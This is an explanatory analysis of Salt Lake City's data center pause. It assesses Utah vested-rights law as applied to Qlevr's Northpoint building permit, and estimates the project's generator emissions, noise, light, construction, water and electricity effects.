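The pause probably can't stop Qlevr's data center if its building permit application was complete before the council voted on 17 November. Under Utah law, a city must generally judge an application by the zoning in force on the day it became complete, and until the vote that zoning allowed data centers on the site. The existing agreement that Stevens reported could give the project a separate claim to the old zoning. If the application was incomplete and the agreement doesn't preserve the old zoning for the project, the ban applies to Qlevr.

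### Where Utah's rule comes from

Lawyers call an applicant's right to be judged under the earlier rules a vested right. Utah's version comes from *Western Land Equities v. City of Logan*, which the Utah Supreme Court decided in 1980. The developers had bought about 18 acres in a manufacturing zone and asked Logan to approve a housing subdivision on the land. The city allowed single-family houses in the zone at the time, but it turned them down and then changed its zoning to keep houses out of that zone. The developers sued and won.

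Courts in most states at the time protected a developer only after it had spent heavily or started building in reliance on the old rules, so developers and cities had to guess how much spending was enough. The Utah court chose an earlier and clearer date, the day the developer applies. If the project meets the zoning in force on that day and the developer proceeds with reasonable diligence, the city must approve it. The court made exceptions for a compelling, countervailing public interest and for zoning changes the city had already begun by that day.

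The court also said that if an application reveals a serious problem for the first time, the city can immediately change its zoning and apply the change to that application. But the city has to act in good faith, and it can't refuse a project merely because the application has prompted current officials to disagree with their predecessors. Both sides in the Northpoint dispute could cite this passage.

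The rule is now in section 10-20-902 of the Utah Code's *Administration of Land Use, Development, and Management Provisions* (2025). It entitles an applicant to a review under the old rules and, if the project conforms to them, to approval. *Vested Rights*, a summary by the Office of the Property Rights Ombudsman, the state agency that helps settle land disputes between owners and governments, explains that applications are reviewed under the old rules because some reviews take a long time. It would be unfair for an applicant to lose its rights because the rules changed during the review.

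### Whether the June application qualifies

Section 10-20-902 protects people who file a "land use application". The June filing was for a building permit, which very likely counts as one. The court in *Western Land Equities* stated its rule as a right to a building permit or subdivision approval, and section 10-20-902 includes rules on building permits. The city could reply that the section mentions land use permits and building permits separately, and that a building permit is mainly about whether a structure is safe. But for a permitted use, city staff check the plans against the zoning during the building permit review. If that application did not count, a landowner might have no way to secure the old rules before the city issued the permit.

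Qlevr's application for a state air permit makes no difference here, because the Division of Air Quality does not decide zoning. It also should not matter that the building permit application does not name Qlevr, since architects often apply for their clients.

It is much less certain that the application was complete. Under section 10-20-902, an application counts as submitted only when it is in the form city ordinances require and the applicant has paid all application fees. The Salt Lake Tribune did not report whether the architect had paid the fees or left anything out.

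A complete application can still contain mistakes. Under the law, completeness is a preliminary check, and staff review the substance of the plans afterward. Asking for a corrected drawing during that review does not make the application incomplete.

An applicant who has paid the fees and given staff a reasonable time can ask the city in writing to decide whether the application is complete. The city then has 30 days to accept it or mail a notice identifying a specific, objective requirement that it fails to meet. If the city mails no notice in time, the law treats the application as complete. If Qlevr's architect made this request in August, the result would have come well before the vote, but it is not known whether the architect did so.

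The architect had five months to pay the fees and supply the basic documents, so the application was more likely complete than not. The city's file would show whether it was. Since 1 October 2026, cities have had to publish a checklist of the plans and documents each type of application needs, which should make the file easier for an outsider to assess.

The project also had to conform to the zoning. Data centers were a permitted use in the business park district, and a building like Qlevr's other two should use well under the limit of 200,000 gallons of water a day. The plans would still have to meet the district's other rules, such as how far a building must stand from the edge of its lot. If a rule does not plainly restrict a project, the law requires staff to interpret it in the applicant's favor.

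If the plans break one of these rules, the city could reject them as drawn, but it probably couldn't block the data center itself. The applicant could usually correct the drawings and stay under the old zoning. It would be more likely to lose the old zoning if the redesign were so large that it amounted to a new application.

### The exception for pending zoning changes

According to the Office of the Property Rights Ombudsman's *Pending Ordinances*, the pending-ordinance exception covers only the wording that a city is already changing when the applicant files. The earliest known step toward the ban is the agenda item of 16 November, so the exception does not apply to an application that was complete before then. The council opposed data centers on the Lone Peak Lofts land in an August straw poll, but that poll came two months after the architect applied and concerned a different site.

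The city had begun two other relevant zoning changes before June, but neither would have blocked a data center. The water amendment, which Mendenhall started in March, extended to other uses a limit that data centers already faced. The other change dates from November 2023, when the council adopted the Northpoint plan. Tarbet gave members a motion to "initiate a Legislative Action" asking the administration to draft new zoning for the area. The new zoning, M-1A, allowed data centers, and a change begun in November 2023 could hold up applications only until May 2024.

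### Whether one public interest finding is enough

The public interest exception gives the city a better chance. It uses the phrase "compelling, countervailing public interest", and the council had to find such an interest to pass the pause under section 10-20-504. The city might therefore argue that the council has already done what the exception requires.

The wording of section 10-20-902 suggests that the finding behind a temporary rule is not enough to refuse an application that meets the old zoning. That finding justifies regulating all or part of a city. To refuse such an application, the "land use authority" must formally find, on the record, that approving it would jeopardize a compelling public interest, and must specify the interest in writing. The land use authority is whoever the city has put in charge of deciding that kind of application, which for a building permit is probably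 a city official and not the council.

The council's finding refers to "a proposed data center" and its neighbors, so an official could draw on it when refusing the permit. The official would still have to explain why this building, given its size and equipment, would do enough harm to justify overriding the applicant's right. If the council's finding were enough, a city could cancel the vested rights of every project of a certain kind by passing a temporary ban, and the requirement to make a finding about each application would mean little.

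The city could reasonably reply that the legislature used the same unusual phrase in both sections and presumably meant the same thing by it. Section 10-20-504 also lets a council stop the construction of any building, which could include one with an application on file. If a city discovered that a hillside was about to slide, a temporary ban that exempted houses with pending permit applications would not protect many people. In that case, however, the city could easily make a separate finding about each house.

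The Office of the Property Rights Ombudsman lists its Advisory Opinion 65 (2009), on a dispute between Sevier Power Company and Sevier County, under the public interest exception. It lists Advisory Opinion 238 (2021), on a dispute between an apartment company and the city of Ephraim, under temporary ordinances. Neither opinion appears under both headings, which suggests that the office has treated the two subjects as separate legal questions.

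The office's summaries also tend to favor the applicant. The one for Opinion 238 starts from the owner's vested right, even though the dispute involved a temporary ordinance. According to the summary of Advisory Opinion 210 (2019), which involved a homebuilder in Plain City, the old rules apply unless the local government "can show" that an exception fits. Salt Lake City would therefore probably need to make a second finding and defend it. But the summaries do not settle the point, and a court would not have to follow the opinions.

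A second finding would be subject to the good-faith test from *Western Land Equities*. The city could cite Mendenhall's remark about massive data centers and argue that Qlevr's application had exposed a serious gap. That argument would be difficult to make, because the zoning tables listed data centers and the planning commission had objected to them two months before the application. A judge might well conclude that the city already knew about the problem and acted only when someone applied to build.

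### If the application was complete

If the application was complete before the vote, the pause would not delay the project much. The city would have to keep reviewing the plans under the old zoning and decide with reasonable diligence. After a reasonable time, the applicant could demand a final decision within 45 days. If the applicant served the demand on 1 December, the city would have until 15 January 2027, four months before the pause expires. If the city missed that deadline, the applicant would have 30 days to go to district court.

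The city also could not use the review to impose the stricter rules its staff are now drafting. It can hold a complete application only to the requirements of state land use law, the ordinances in force when the application became complete, and some existing engineering specifications. For example, if the council adopts a new minimum distance between data centers and homes next spring, Qlevr's building will not have to meet it. General laws on noise and air pollution would still apply once the data center was running.

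The applicant's position would become even stronger once the city issued the permit. A city may not revoke a building permit or do anything that has that effect. It may add requirements only if the permit holder asks for them or the state building code makes them necessary. However, the permit can expire, and the holder must proceed with reasonable diligence, so Qlevr could not keep its approval indefinitely without building.

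### If the application was incomplete

If a required document or fee was still missing on 17 November, the law treats the application as not yet submitted. If the architect completed it during the pause, staff would apply the rules then in force, which prohibit data centers.

Iron County, in southern Utah, made the same distinction when it passed its own pause in May. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that the county's pause covers "new and incomplete applications", and the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Utah’s Emerging Framework for Responsible Data Center Development* describes it as "prospective only". The Tribune's reports on Salt Lake City's ordinance mention no such wording. If the ordinance has none, that would not hurt an applicant with a complete application, because section 10-20-902 applies whether or not an ordinance repeats it.

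Qlevr could dispute the city's view that something was missing from its application. It would go first to the city's appeal authority, a body or official that hears land use appeals, and then to district court within 30 days of the written decision. The city would have to identify a specific ordinance requirement that the application failed to meet.

Otherwise, Qlevr's best option would be to wait until the pause expires on 16 May 2027 and complete the application the next day. That would work only if the council had not yet adopted permanent rules that exclude the project. It would also depend on when the council formally began writing those rules, because the pending-ordinance exception could apply to an application completed in May.

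If the council's instructions to staff on 17 November formally started the zoning change, the exception would expire on the same day as the pause. If the council waited until 1 March to start the change formally, it could argue that the exception protected its draft rules until 28 August. The legislature's provision against stacked delays might not prevent this, because its 180 days run from the start of the zoning change.

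The landowner might also try zoning estoppel, a rule that Utah courts use when a city has misled someone about what it would allow. The owner does not need an application, but must show that the city made representations about the permitted uses, that the owner substantially changed its economic position because of them, and that it would be unfair for the city to go back on them. The ombudsman's office says this is usually difficult to establish. A letter from city staff confirming that a data center could go on the site would greatly help the owner's case, but there is no public evidence of one.

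### If an agreement protects the site

Stevens said the news of an existing agreement came from the city council, but the agreement's parties, date and terms are unknown. The Salt Lake Tribune's report on the vote did not mention the agreement.

It may be a development agreement, since those can do what Stevens described. In a deal for a different part of the city, near the state fairgrounds, Salt Lake City agreed to "vest" the developer LHM for 40 years in the land use ordinances in force when the two sides signed, according to a City Council summary. If the owner of the Northpoint site has a similar contract that covers data centers, it could keep the old zoning for years even if nobody had applied for a permit.

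Little evidence ties the agreement to the Scannell campus. The city's 2023 policy required development agreements for rezones in the part of Northpoint with most of the homes. Qlevr's site is on the other side of 2200 West and needed no rezone. The Salt Lake City Council's web page about construction on 2200 West doesn't mention an agreement.

The same page describes one occasion when the city and a developer might have made an agreement. In 2023, Scannell's permit for a new road along 2900 West was on hold until the city annexed some county land, and council staff were looking for a solution. Cities sometimes sign agreements with landowners when they annex land. But nothing connects that annexation to the agreement in Stevens's report, and the council may have meant a different kind of document.

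A development agreement would protect the project from the pause only if it covered this parcel, was still in force, and froze the list of permitted uses. A promise about roads or sewers would not be enough. Qlevr would also need the right to rely on the agreement, either as a party or through the landowner. Many development agreements let the city apply later rules in an emergency or for public safety. If this one did, the dispute could again depend on the council's findings about harm.

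The council's statement is still significant because a city has little reason to volunteer that its new ban may not work. Members had probably heard this from their lawyers. The council cited an agreement rather than the permit application, perhaps because it doubted that the application was complete or thought the agreement made that question irrelevant.

### The moratorium in Inver Grove Heights

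Qlevr has already defeated one moratorium this year. In June, the council in Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, passed a one-year ban by three votes to two, although the company had threatened to sue (Keller and Fitzgerald, 2026, *Inver Grove Heights City Council votes to pass data center moratorium*). Qlevr sued in July. The property's owner joined it in calling the ban unlawful, and Qlevr said the city had designed the ban specifically to stop its project.

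Inver Grove Heights officials said losing Qlevr's lawsuit could cost the city at least $20 million in damages, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium* (2026). Qlevr's lawyers offered to drop the lawsuit without payment if the city exempted the project. The council accepted on 14 September, less than three months after passing the moratorium, which stayed in place for everyone else. Council member Tony Scales, who had voted for the moratorium, also voted for the exemption. He said that if the city kept fighting, it would pay a lot of money and "it's still going to happen".

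The exemption came from a settlement, so it did not establish that the moratorium was illegal. But it shows that Qlevr will sue over a project of this size and that the company wanted the building more than damages. Qlevr would probably have a better claim in Utah, where a complete application is usually enough to secure the old zoning. Minnesota courts generally require more than an application.

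Salt Lake City may face less financial risk. Utah law prohibits money damages for claims under section 10-20-905, which covers disputes about whether an application is complete and about slow decisions. Qlevr could still ask a court to order the city to process or approve the permit, and it might seek damages on other grounds, such as the constitutional protection of property. The city's main risk would be paying legal costs and still being unable to stop the data center, which is close to what Scales described.

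The shorter pause in Salt Lake City also gives Qlevr less reason to sue immediately. If it expected that it could build in May, waiting might cost less than a lawsuit. Waiting would be risky, though, because the permanent rules could keep data centers away from homes. A company with a complete application would do better to insist on a decision now.

### Persuasion and possible lawsuits

Petro's plan to use "soft power" makes sense if the city can't force Qlevr to stop. She could press the company to move the generators away from 2200 West, limit testing to weekday afternoons or build a sound wall like the one it proposed in Minnesota. These changes would cost Qlevr far less than abandoning the building.

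Petro has recently seen a developer cooperate. Lone Peak Lofts, which wanted to rezone land down the road, changed its plans after talking to neighbors, Scholl reported. It bought a house to replace with an access road, which would keep industrial traffic off a residential street, and offered trees and stone walls along the property lines. Petro called the company "incredibly responsive." But Lone Peak had never wanted a data center, and it needed the council's vote. Qlevr doesn't need that vote or Petro's approval if it has a vested right.

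City staff also could not delay a complete permit application to win concessions, because the law requires a timely decision and forbids extra requirements. Any concessions Petro obtained would have to be voluntary, and residents could rely on them only if Qlevr put them in a contract or in its permit plans.

The Tribune's report, published only two days after the vote, mentions no lawsuit or appeal. Either side could ask the ombudsman's office for an advisory opinion on whether the June application had vested. That would cost much less than a lawsuit, and a clear answer might persuade the losing side to concede.

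## Generator exhaust, noise, light and construction

Noise is the best supported of the four physical harms in the council's finding. Qlevr's data center would probably be no larger than about five megawatts. At that size, it would add little to the Salt Lake Valley's overall pollution, although people just downwind could breathe generator exhaust during tests and outages. Its lights and construction would probably disturb the neighbors no more than a warehouse on the same lot would. The finding, as The Salt Lake Tribune quoted it, contains no measurements, so the evidence has to come from other data centers, most of them much larger.

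### When emergency generators run

Federal rules allow each emergency generator up to 100 hours a year of testing and maintenance and set no limit on its use in an emergency. Most generators need far less than 100 hours. For example, half an hour of testing a month adds up to six hours a year.

Aligned operates three data centers on a 55-acre campus in West Jordan, a suburb southwest of Salt Lake City. A company spokesperson said its generators sit "mostly idle throughout the year" apart from brief tests, grid emergencies and planned utility outages, according to KSL's *Some data center companies are working to be 'good neighbors'*. But Susan Jurges, who lives across the street, has tracked the generators herself. She said in The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘I literally just leave my house’* (2026) that they started at random times of day or night, sometimes ran for more than two hours, and in October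 ran nearly every day for two weeks.

Both accounts could be partly true. If a campus had 60 generators and tested each one monthly, neighbors would hear two tests a day on average, while each engine sat idle almost all year. (Runs of two hours at night are harder to square with "brief" testing, though outages might explain some of them.)

A five-megawatt data center would need only a few engines. The Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *Class II Air Quality Operating Permit* for a site in Reno lists emergency generators of 3,490 kilowatts each. Two that size would cover five megawatts, and a third could serve as a spare. Testing each of the three once a month would cause three short interruptions, or one if the operator ran them together.

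### The valley's air

Diesel exhaust contains fine particles, which people can inhale deep into their lungs, and nitrogen oxides, gases that form when fuel burns at high temperature. Salt Lake City's geography makes both worse. In winter, warm air often settles over the valley and traps cold, dirty air beneath it. In summer, sunlight turns pollutants, including nitrogen oxides, into ozone. Grist's *These data center developers asked Trump for an exemption from pollution rules*, which covers Novva, another data center company in the area, describes both problems.

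Tim Davis, who heads the Utah Department of Environmental Quality, told lawmakers in August 2026 that the region already violates the federal ozone standard, according to KSL's *Utah has 'major gaps' in regulating noise, temperature from new data centers*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled in 2009 that the Salt Lake area failed the daily standard for fine particles, but it is unclear whether that designation still stands.

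Davis added that a major new natural gas source on the Wasatch Front, the urban strip that includes Salt Lake City, would be "difficult, if not impossible", referring to data centers that generate their own power around the clock. Qlevr plans to use the grid, so the state will review it as a much smaller source.

### How much five megawatts of diesel would emit

If the Northpoint generators produced five megawatts for 100 hours in one year, they would generate 500,000 kilowatt-hours. This is a high estimate for a year without a long outage, because operators usually test engines for fewer hours and often below full power.

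Generator emissions depend heavily on the type of engine. The EPA sets limits in numbered tiers, and a large emergency generator has to meet only Tier 2, which allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. Tier 4 allows 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) gives a figure for diesel power with no pollution controls that converts to about 15.2 grams.

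The last column below uses trucks as a comparison because Northpoint has lived with them since the warehouses came. It assumes that a diesel tractor-trailer emits a round figure of five grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, though newer trucks can emit considerably less.

| Engine | Nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour | Total for 100 hours at 5 MW | Equivalent truck travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.2 g | 8.4 tons | 1.5 million miles |
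| Tier 2 | 6.4 g (with hydrocarbons) | 3.5 tons | 640,000 miles |
| Tier 4 | 0.67 g | 0.4 tons | 67,000 miles |

If each truck trip covered ten miles within the valley, the Tier 2 total would equal about 175 trips a day for a year, which a single very large warehouse could plausibly generate. The Tier 4 total would equal about 18 trips a day.

Permits in Virginia point to a similar amount. The environmental group Sierra Club counted about 10,500 diesel generators at data centers in Northern Virginia, totaling nearly 27 gigawatts. Their permits allow about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 650 tons of fine particles, presumably per year, according to KPCW's *Utah environmentalists worry about proposed EPA rule to skip public comment* (2026). The Sierra Club compared the Virginia total to a large coal plant, which is fair for the whole fleet, but Northpoint's five-megawatt share would be about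 one part in 5,000, or 2.4 tons of nitrogen oxides and about 240 pounds of particles.

Data centers that burn gas for their main power supply present an even greater contrast. Joule Capital Partners wants to install more than 400 gas engines for a 4,000-acre data center in Millard County, in western Utah. The engines could emit more than 4,100 tons of health-harming pollutants a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Company seeks permits for six gas power plants to run data center* (2026). Much of the debate in Utah about data centers and air quality concerns projects like this one.

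The annual total understates the risk to the homes across from the site, because the generators would release their exhaust in one place, while trucks spread theirs along miles of road. At full power, five megawatts of Tier 2 engines could emit about 70 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. The amount reaching a house would depend on the wind, the height of the exhaust stacks and the distance to the house. Neither the stack height nor the distance is public, so the council's finding on air could be right for the nearest few homes even though the effect on the valley would be slight.

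Qlevr could reduce that risk by buying Tier 4 engines. An unnamed data center engineer recommended them to the small city of Linn Valley, Kansas, in the city's *I asked a data-center engineer the hard questions*. The engines' advantage is smaller in short tests than the table suggests, because most use a catalyst that has to heat up before it works properly. An operator can also reduce the risk by postponing routine tests on days when pollution is trapped in the valley, but the generators would still have to run during an outage.

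### How the state reviews the generators

An Approval Order is the Division of Air Quality's permit to install and run a source of pollution. A project needs one if it emits at least five tons a year of a common regulated pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, according to *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a guide to data center permits. The thresholds are lower for especially toxic pollutants, at 500 pounds a year of any one or 2,000 pounds of all of them together.

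The Tier 2 engines in the example would stay below the five-ton threshold at 100 hours a year and cross it at about 142. Qlevr applied anyway, perhaps because it plans spare engines or because regulators consider what a generator could emit rather than what it probably will. The EPA has long advised regulators to assume 500 hours a year for an emergency generator when they have no better figure, which would bring the Tier 2 total to almost 18 tons.

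The review begins with an engineer checking the equipment and the emissions estimates. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that Qlevr's application was still at this stage in November. If the division is satisfied, it publishes a draft order and takes public comments for at least 30 days. Anyone can ask for a hearing, but the division can decline. Opponents can challenge the final decision through an administrative appeal and in court.

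In July, the EPA proposed to drop the federal requirement for public comment on smaller sources, arguing that it slows projects with little environmental effect. Bryce Bird, the division's director, said Utah had no plans to drop its own comment period, KPCW reported. Northpoint residents should still be able to comment. They would do best to ask for specific conditions, such as cleaner engines, a lower cap on testing hours or no tests on bad air days, because objections to the data center itself would have little effect.

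### Where the noise comes from

Generators are usually the loudest equipment at a data center, but they run only occasionally, while cooling fans and electrical transformers run day and night. *Hermantown Industrial* (2026), a noise study by the engineering firm Kimley-Horn for a proposed Minnesota campus, modeled normal operation, daytime generator tests and emergencies. Normal operation determined how much noise control the campus would need, because it continues at night, when the developer's self-imposed noise limit would apply.

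Closed-loop cooling saves water but still needs fans to remove the heat. DataBank, which has six data centers in Utah, showed KSL one where outside air cools the pipes in cold months and fans and coolers take over in warm ones. If Qlevr's system works the same way, it would be loudest in summer, when people sleep with their windows open.

The most thorough recent review of data center noise is *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, by Bray and Dominici (2026). The two Harvard biostatisticians searched medical and scientific databases through July 2026, along with court filings, government records and news archives, and found no peer-reviewed sound measurements at any named large data center in the United States. Most published readings come from journalists, officials or residents, often with consumer meters. The readings range from 39 to more than 70 decibels, but their distances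 and times vary too much to average them. Data centers also tend to enter the record because someone complained, so quiet ones are probably missing.

Complaints are usually about a steady tone, most often a low hum between about 70 and 140 hertz. Transformers on the American grid hum at 120 hertz. The frequency of a fan's tone, in hertz, is its number of blades times its revolutions per minute, divided by 60, so a six-blade fan turning at 1,180 revolutions per minute produces 118 hertz. Consultants worked backward from a 118-hertz tone in broadcast audio to identify the likely fans at a data center in North Dakota. City staff could predict the hum's frequency from a developer's equipment list before construction.

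A data center can comply with a noise limit and still keep people awake with low tones, which travel farther than high ones, bend around walls and pass more easily into houses. Noise is usually measured in A-weighted decibels, which count low tones for less because human ears are less sensitive to them.

### How far the noise carries

In the open, sound from a single machine falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. A ten-decibel drop sounds roughly half as loud. The best field measurements in Bray and Dominici's review come from a Microsoft data center in Australia, where acoustic consultants measured one enclosed diesel generator at 75 to 77 decibels from one meter away and 52 to 58 decibels from 20 to 60 meters away.

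These figures are useful for Northpoint even though Microsoft's site is far larger, because they describe one machine. If a similar generator produced 52 decibels at 60 meters, it would produce about 46 at 120 meters, and three running together would produce about 51 at that distance. The real levels could be higher, because the consultants measured a generator that was supplying no power, and an engine under load is louder.

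The EPA's long-standing benchmark for outdoor annoyance, which Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list, is 55 decibels averaged over a day and night. The average adds ten decibels to nighttime sound, so a machine running constantly at about 49 decibels reaches the benchmark. Fans running all night at 51 decibels would exceed the benchmark, while a half-hour generator test at the same level would barely affect the average.

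The following reports and measurements come from operating data centers. They are not directly comparable, but they give some idea of what neighbors hear:

| Data center | Sound, in decibels | Circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, West Jordan, Utah | 70 | About a block from the campus | KSL |
| Amazon, Prince William County, Virginia | 58 to 65, then 48 to 55 | Before and after new fans | Bray and Dominici |
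| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | 51 to 53 | At a residential property line, with gas turbines running | Bray and Dominici |
| DataBank, Salt Lake Valley | No audible noise | In the nearest neighborhood | KSL |

The DataBank site is the closest match in size, at 49,000 square feet against about 55,000 for Qlevr's other designs. Some neighbors told KSL they had no complaints. This is encouraging for Northpoint, but the evidence comes from one visit to a site that the company chose to show, and KSL did not report how far away the nearest homes were. In West Jordan, the first Aligned building was planned at 300,000 square feet, according to Area Development's *Aligned Energy Plans West Jordan, Utah, Data Center* (2018), and the campus has since grown to three data centers.

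Being small reduces a data center's exhaust more than its noise. A data center with a twentieth as many generators as a large campus emits about a twentieth of the exhaust, other things being equal. With a twentieth as many of the same fans, it would be only about 13 decibels quieter at the same distance, or a little less than half as loud to a listener. A small data center across the road from a house could be louder there than a large one half a mile away.

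Some of the worst reports of data center noise have little bearing on Northpoint. *Noise pollution from data centers is coming* (Eggers, 2026) described possibly dangerous noise near xAI's campus on the Tennessee-Mississippi border. That campus has a capacity of about two gigawatts, some 400 times the upper estimate for Northpoint, and generates power on site with gas.

Northpoint lies between an airport and an interstate, and their noise could mask the hum of Qlevr's data center. The Australian consultants could not isolate Microsoft's noise at the nearest homes because traffic and other industry drowned it out. But plane noise is intermittent, and a hum may be most noticeable between flights.

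### Whether the noise would cause physical harm

Bray and Dominici found no study of health among people living near data centers. Research on low-frequency noise in general consistently links it to annoyance, but the evidence that it disturbs sleep is weaker. Links between noise and heart disease are better established, but mostly for road, rail and aircraft noise. Bray and Dominici treat harm from data center noise as a hypothesis. The council's phrase "physical harms" is stronger than this evidence supports, although it seems reasonable to worry about the sleep of people living across the road from a machine that would run all night.

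### Noise limits and what the industry offers

Utah has no statewide noise limit for data centers. "We don't have noise regulatory authority," Davis told lawmakers, KSL reported. Local governments set the rules, but most local ordinances deal with loud parties, so most complaints about data centers lead to no action, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a Washington research group. In South Whitehall, Pennsylvania, the noise ordinance covered a proposed data center's chillers and transformers in normal use but not its generators, according to Kimley-Horn's *Allentown Data Center* (2026).

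Reporting on the pause has not included the decibel limit that would apply to Qlevr at the homes on 2200 West. Joe Minarik, DataBank's chief operating officer, told KSL that local rules in the valley already set noise requirements and that his company was "below them all the time". But compliance might not settle a dispute. In Virginia, Vantage's readings were below the county limit of 55 decibels, and residents still reported a hum and vibration.

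Lawsuits are another way to address noise. Freedman (2026) reported in *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* that residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, sued over a hum from a Microsoft data center. They say the hum is lowering property values. The hum is hard to measure, which may make the case hard to prove.

Companies can prevent much of the noise, and doing so before construction is much cheaper. DataBank says it spends heavily on sound dampening around its generators and cooling equipment. Amazon's new fans in Virginia cut the noise by about ten decibels, but the community estimated their cost at $30 million. According to Epsilon Associates' *Reference Sound Level Report* (2026), DC Blox set a limit of 65 decibels at the property boundary of its planned Indianapolis data center, which has a first phase of 10 megawatts, and promised to minimize low-frequency noise.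 A constant 65 decibels would be far too loud beside a bedroom, so the effect on residents depends largely on how far the nearest house is from the boundary.

A wall like the one Qlevr proposed in Minnesota would block the roar of a generator better than a low hum. Slower, larger fans would reduce the hum more than a wall would. The engineer who advised Linn Valley said he had seen newcomers to the industry sincerely believe they could control the sound and then fail. He recommended an independent study of noise at the property line, including while the generators run. Salt Lake City's council could require a similar study in its permanent rules.

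### Light and construction

The finding on light has the least evidence. Bray and Dominici say a health study near data centers should account for light at night, but they give no measurements. A data center needs lighting for security and for staff who work at night. A distribution warehouse also needs lighting for its truck yards and loading docks, usually over a larger area, and its trucks add light from their headlights. Shielded, downward-facing lamps would solve most of the problem for either building. They would also help the migratory birds that Petro wants to protect, since bright lights can draw birds off course at night.

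In West Jordan, Jurges lost her view of the mountains, though she told The Salt Lake Tribune that she could have lived with that. The Northpoint building would probably block less of the view than a warehouse would.

Construction would bother people more, at least for a while. Qlevr estimates that Charlestown would take 14 to 16 months to build, which is long for a building of 55,000 square feet. The cost helps explain the schedule. At $105 million, the building would cost about $1,900 per square foot, many times more than a plain warehouse. Much of the extra money pays for electrical and cooling equipment, which crews install partly indoors. The noisiest early work, such as grading the site and pouring concrete, should be much smaller in scale than it was for the million-square-foot warehouse that kept residents awake in 2023.

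If the work disturbs an acre or more, the builder also needs coverage under a state stormwater permit and a plan to keep mud and pollution out of nearby water. The state gives no separate public notice of this coverage for individual projects, according to the *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah*.

The council's finding calls the effects of construction "significant", and people on 2200 West have good reason to agree, but construction is a weak reason to single out data centers. The site is an open lot in an area zoned for large commercial buildings, and the pause does not stop anyone from building a warehouse there.

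## Water use and electricity bills

The council also justified the pause as a way to protect the city's water and keep residents' electricity bills from rising. Neither argument is convincing for a data center of about five megawatts. With closed-loop cooling, it would probably add less than 0.02 percent to the city's water use. It would add about 0.15 percent to the Utah sales of Rocky Mountain Power, the utility that supplies most of the state. Both arguments are stronger for larger data centers, which the pause also blocks.

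### How cooling uses water and electricity

An operator that uses evaporative cooling has to replace the water its cooling tower loses to the air. It also has to drain the tower regularly, because minerals build up in the water left behind.

Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.55 kilowatt-hours of heat. A data center running constantly at five megawatts gives off 120,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so removing it all by evaporation would take about 47,000 gallons. Water drained from the cooling tower could bring the daily total to around 60,000 gallons. Actual use would be lower in winter, when cold air removes some of the heat.

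Closed-loop cooling reduces demand on the city's water system but adds some demand to the power grid. A closed loop releases heat into the outside air, which can't cool the water below the air's own temperature, so on hot days most operators also run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. Chillers use much more electricity than a cooling tower, and they use the most on summer afternoons, when air conditioners are running all over Utah.

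Producing the extra electricity can also use water, because many power plants have cooling towers. A 2012 review by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory gave typical figures of about 690 gallons per megawatt-hour for coal plants with towers and 200 for efficient gas plants. If chillers used an extra 4,000 megawatt-hours a year, for example, the plants would evaporate between 0.8 million and 2.8 million gallons. Evaporative cooling at the data center could use 17 million or more, so a closed loop should still save water overall.

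### What the city's water limit covers

Under the text that Salt Lake City staff sent to the council in June, the limit of 200,000 gallons a day applies to the combined total from all water meters serving a land use, so an owner can't avoid it by installing several. The limit also applies to expansions, and a business already above it can expand only if its water use does not rise.

Data centers are not exempt, unlike homes, farms, schools, places of worship, hospitals, and government facilities that mainly provide social services. An applicant must certify how much water it expects to use, and the city's Department of Public Utilities can demand a report to support the figure. The section sets no penalty for a wrong forecast, though the city presumably has general powers to enforce its zoning.

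Because the limit covers only drinking water, a data center could use any amount of recycled or untreated water. The limit also treats a gallon that evaporates the same as one that goes down a drain, although only the second can be treated and returned to a river or lake.

### How much water the Northpoint project might use

The city's limit allows 73 million gallons a year. The Provo developer's maximum of 12,000 gallons a day would be 6 percent of that.

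The Provo figure is probably too high for Northpoint. It was the maximum for a 130,000-square-foot building, more than twice the likely size of Qlevr's. KSL did not report whether that maximum applied to the opening five-megawatt stage or to a later expansion to 50 megawatts. Filling the loop in Qlevr's Minnesota design would take less water than the Provo building would use in six days at its maximum, and Qlevr expected to need very little water afterward.

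The city's water system had delivered a little more than 20.5 billion gallons by 31 October, according to KSL's *Salt Lake City tried to save 10 million gallons of water*. That is about 67 million gallons a day. The system has more than 90,000 connections to homes and businesses, and about 17 average connections use 12,000 gallons in a day.

The table also includes the immigration detention center that prompted the city to tighten its limit in March. City officials estimated that the center would use one to two million gallons a day, according to KSL's *Salt Lake City adopts emergency water ordinance that also complicates ICE facility*.

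| Use | Gallons a day | Share of the city's limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provo data center, closed loop | At most 12,000 | 6% | KSL |
| Five-megawatt data center, evaporative cooling | 47,000 to 60,000 | 24% to 30% | Calculated above |
| City limit | 200,000 | 100% | Salt Lake City |
| Proposed detention center, 7,500 people | 1 million to 2 million | 500% to 1,000% | KSL |

A five-megawatt data center would comply with the limit under either cooling method, so the limit would not have stopped the Northpoint project or forced Qlevr to choose the method that uses less water.

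### What the pause adds to the limit

The pause will save no water before it expires, and any savings have to come from the permanent rules. Qlevr expected its Indiana data center to take more than a year to build, so a similar one approved in Northpoint this winter would not open until about 2028.

Mendenhall wants time to write the rules because the technology is changing quickly. She told The Salt Lake Tribune that questions about data centers' water use were "tremendously in flux". Data centers differ in how they use water, and she thinks the city should review new ones before approving them, KSL reported.

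This is a reasonable argument for studying the subject, but it doesn't show that the existing limit has failed. The limit is set in gallons, so it applies whatever equipment a developer installs. If a new cooling system needed 300,000 gallons a day, the city could already refuse it.

A better argument is that the limit is too loose. It would allow evaporative cooling at a data center of roughly 17 to 21 megawatts, about four times Qlevr's likely size. Because the limit is a yearly average, an operator that used almost no water in the other eight months could use nearly 600,000 gallons a day from June through September, when the city has the least water to spare.

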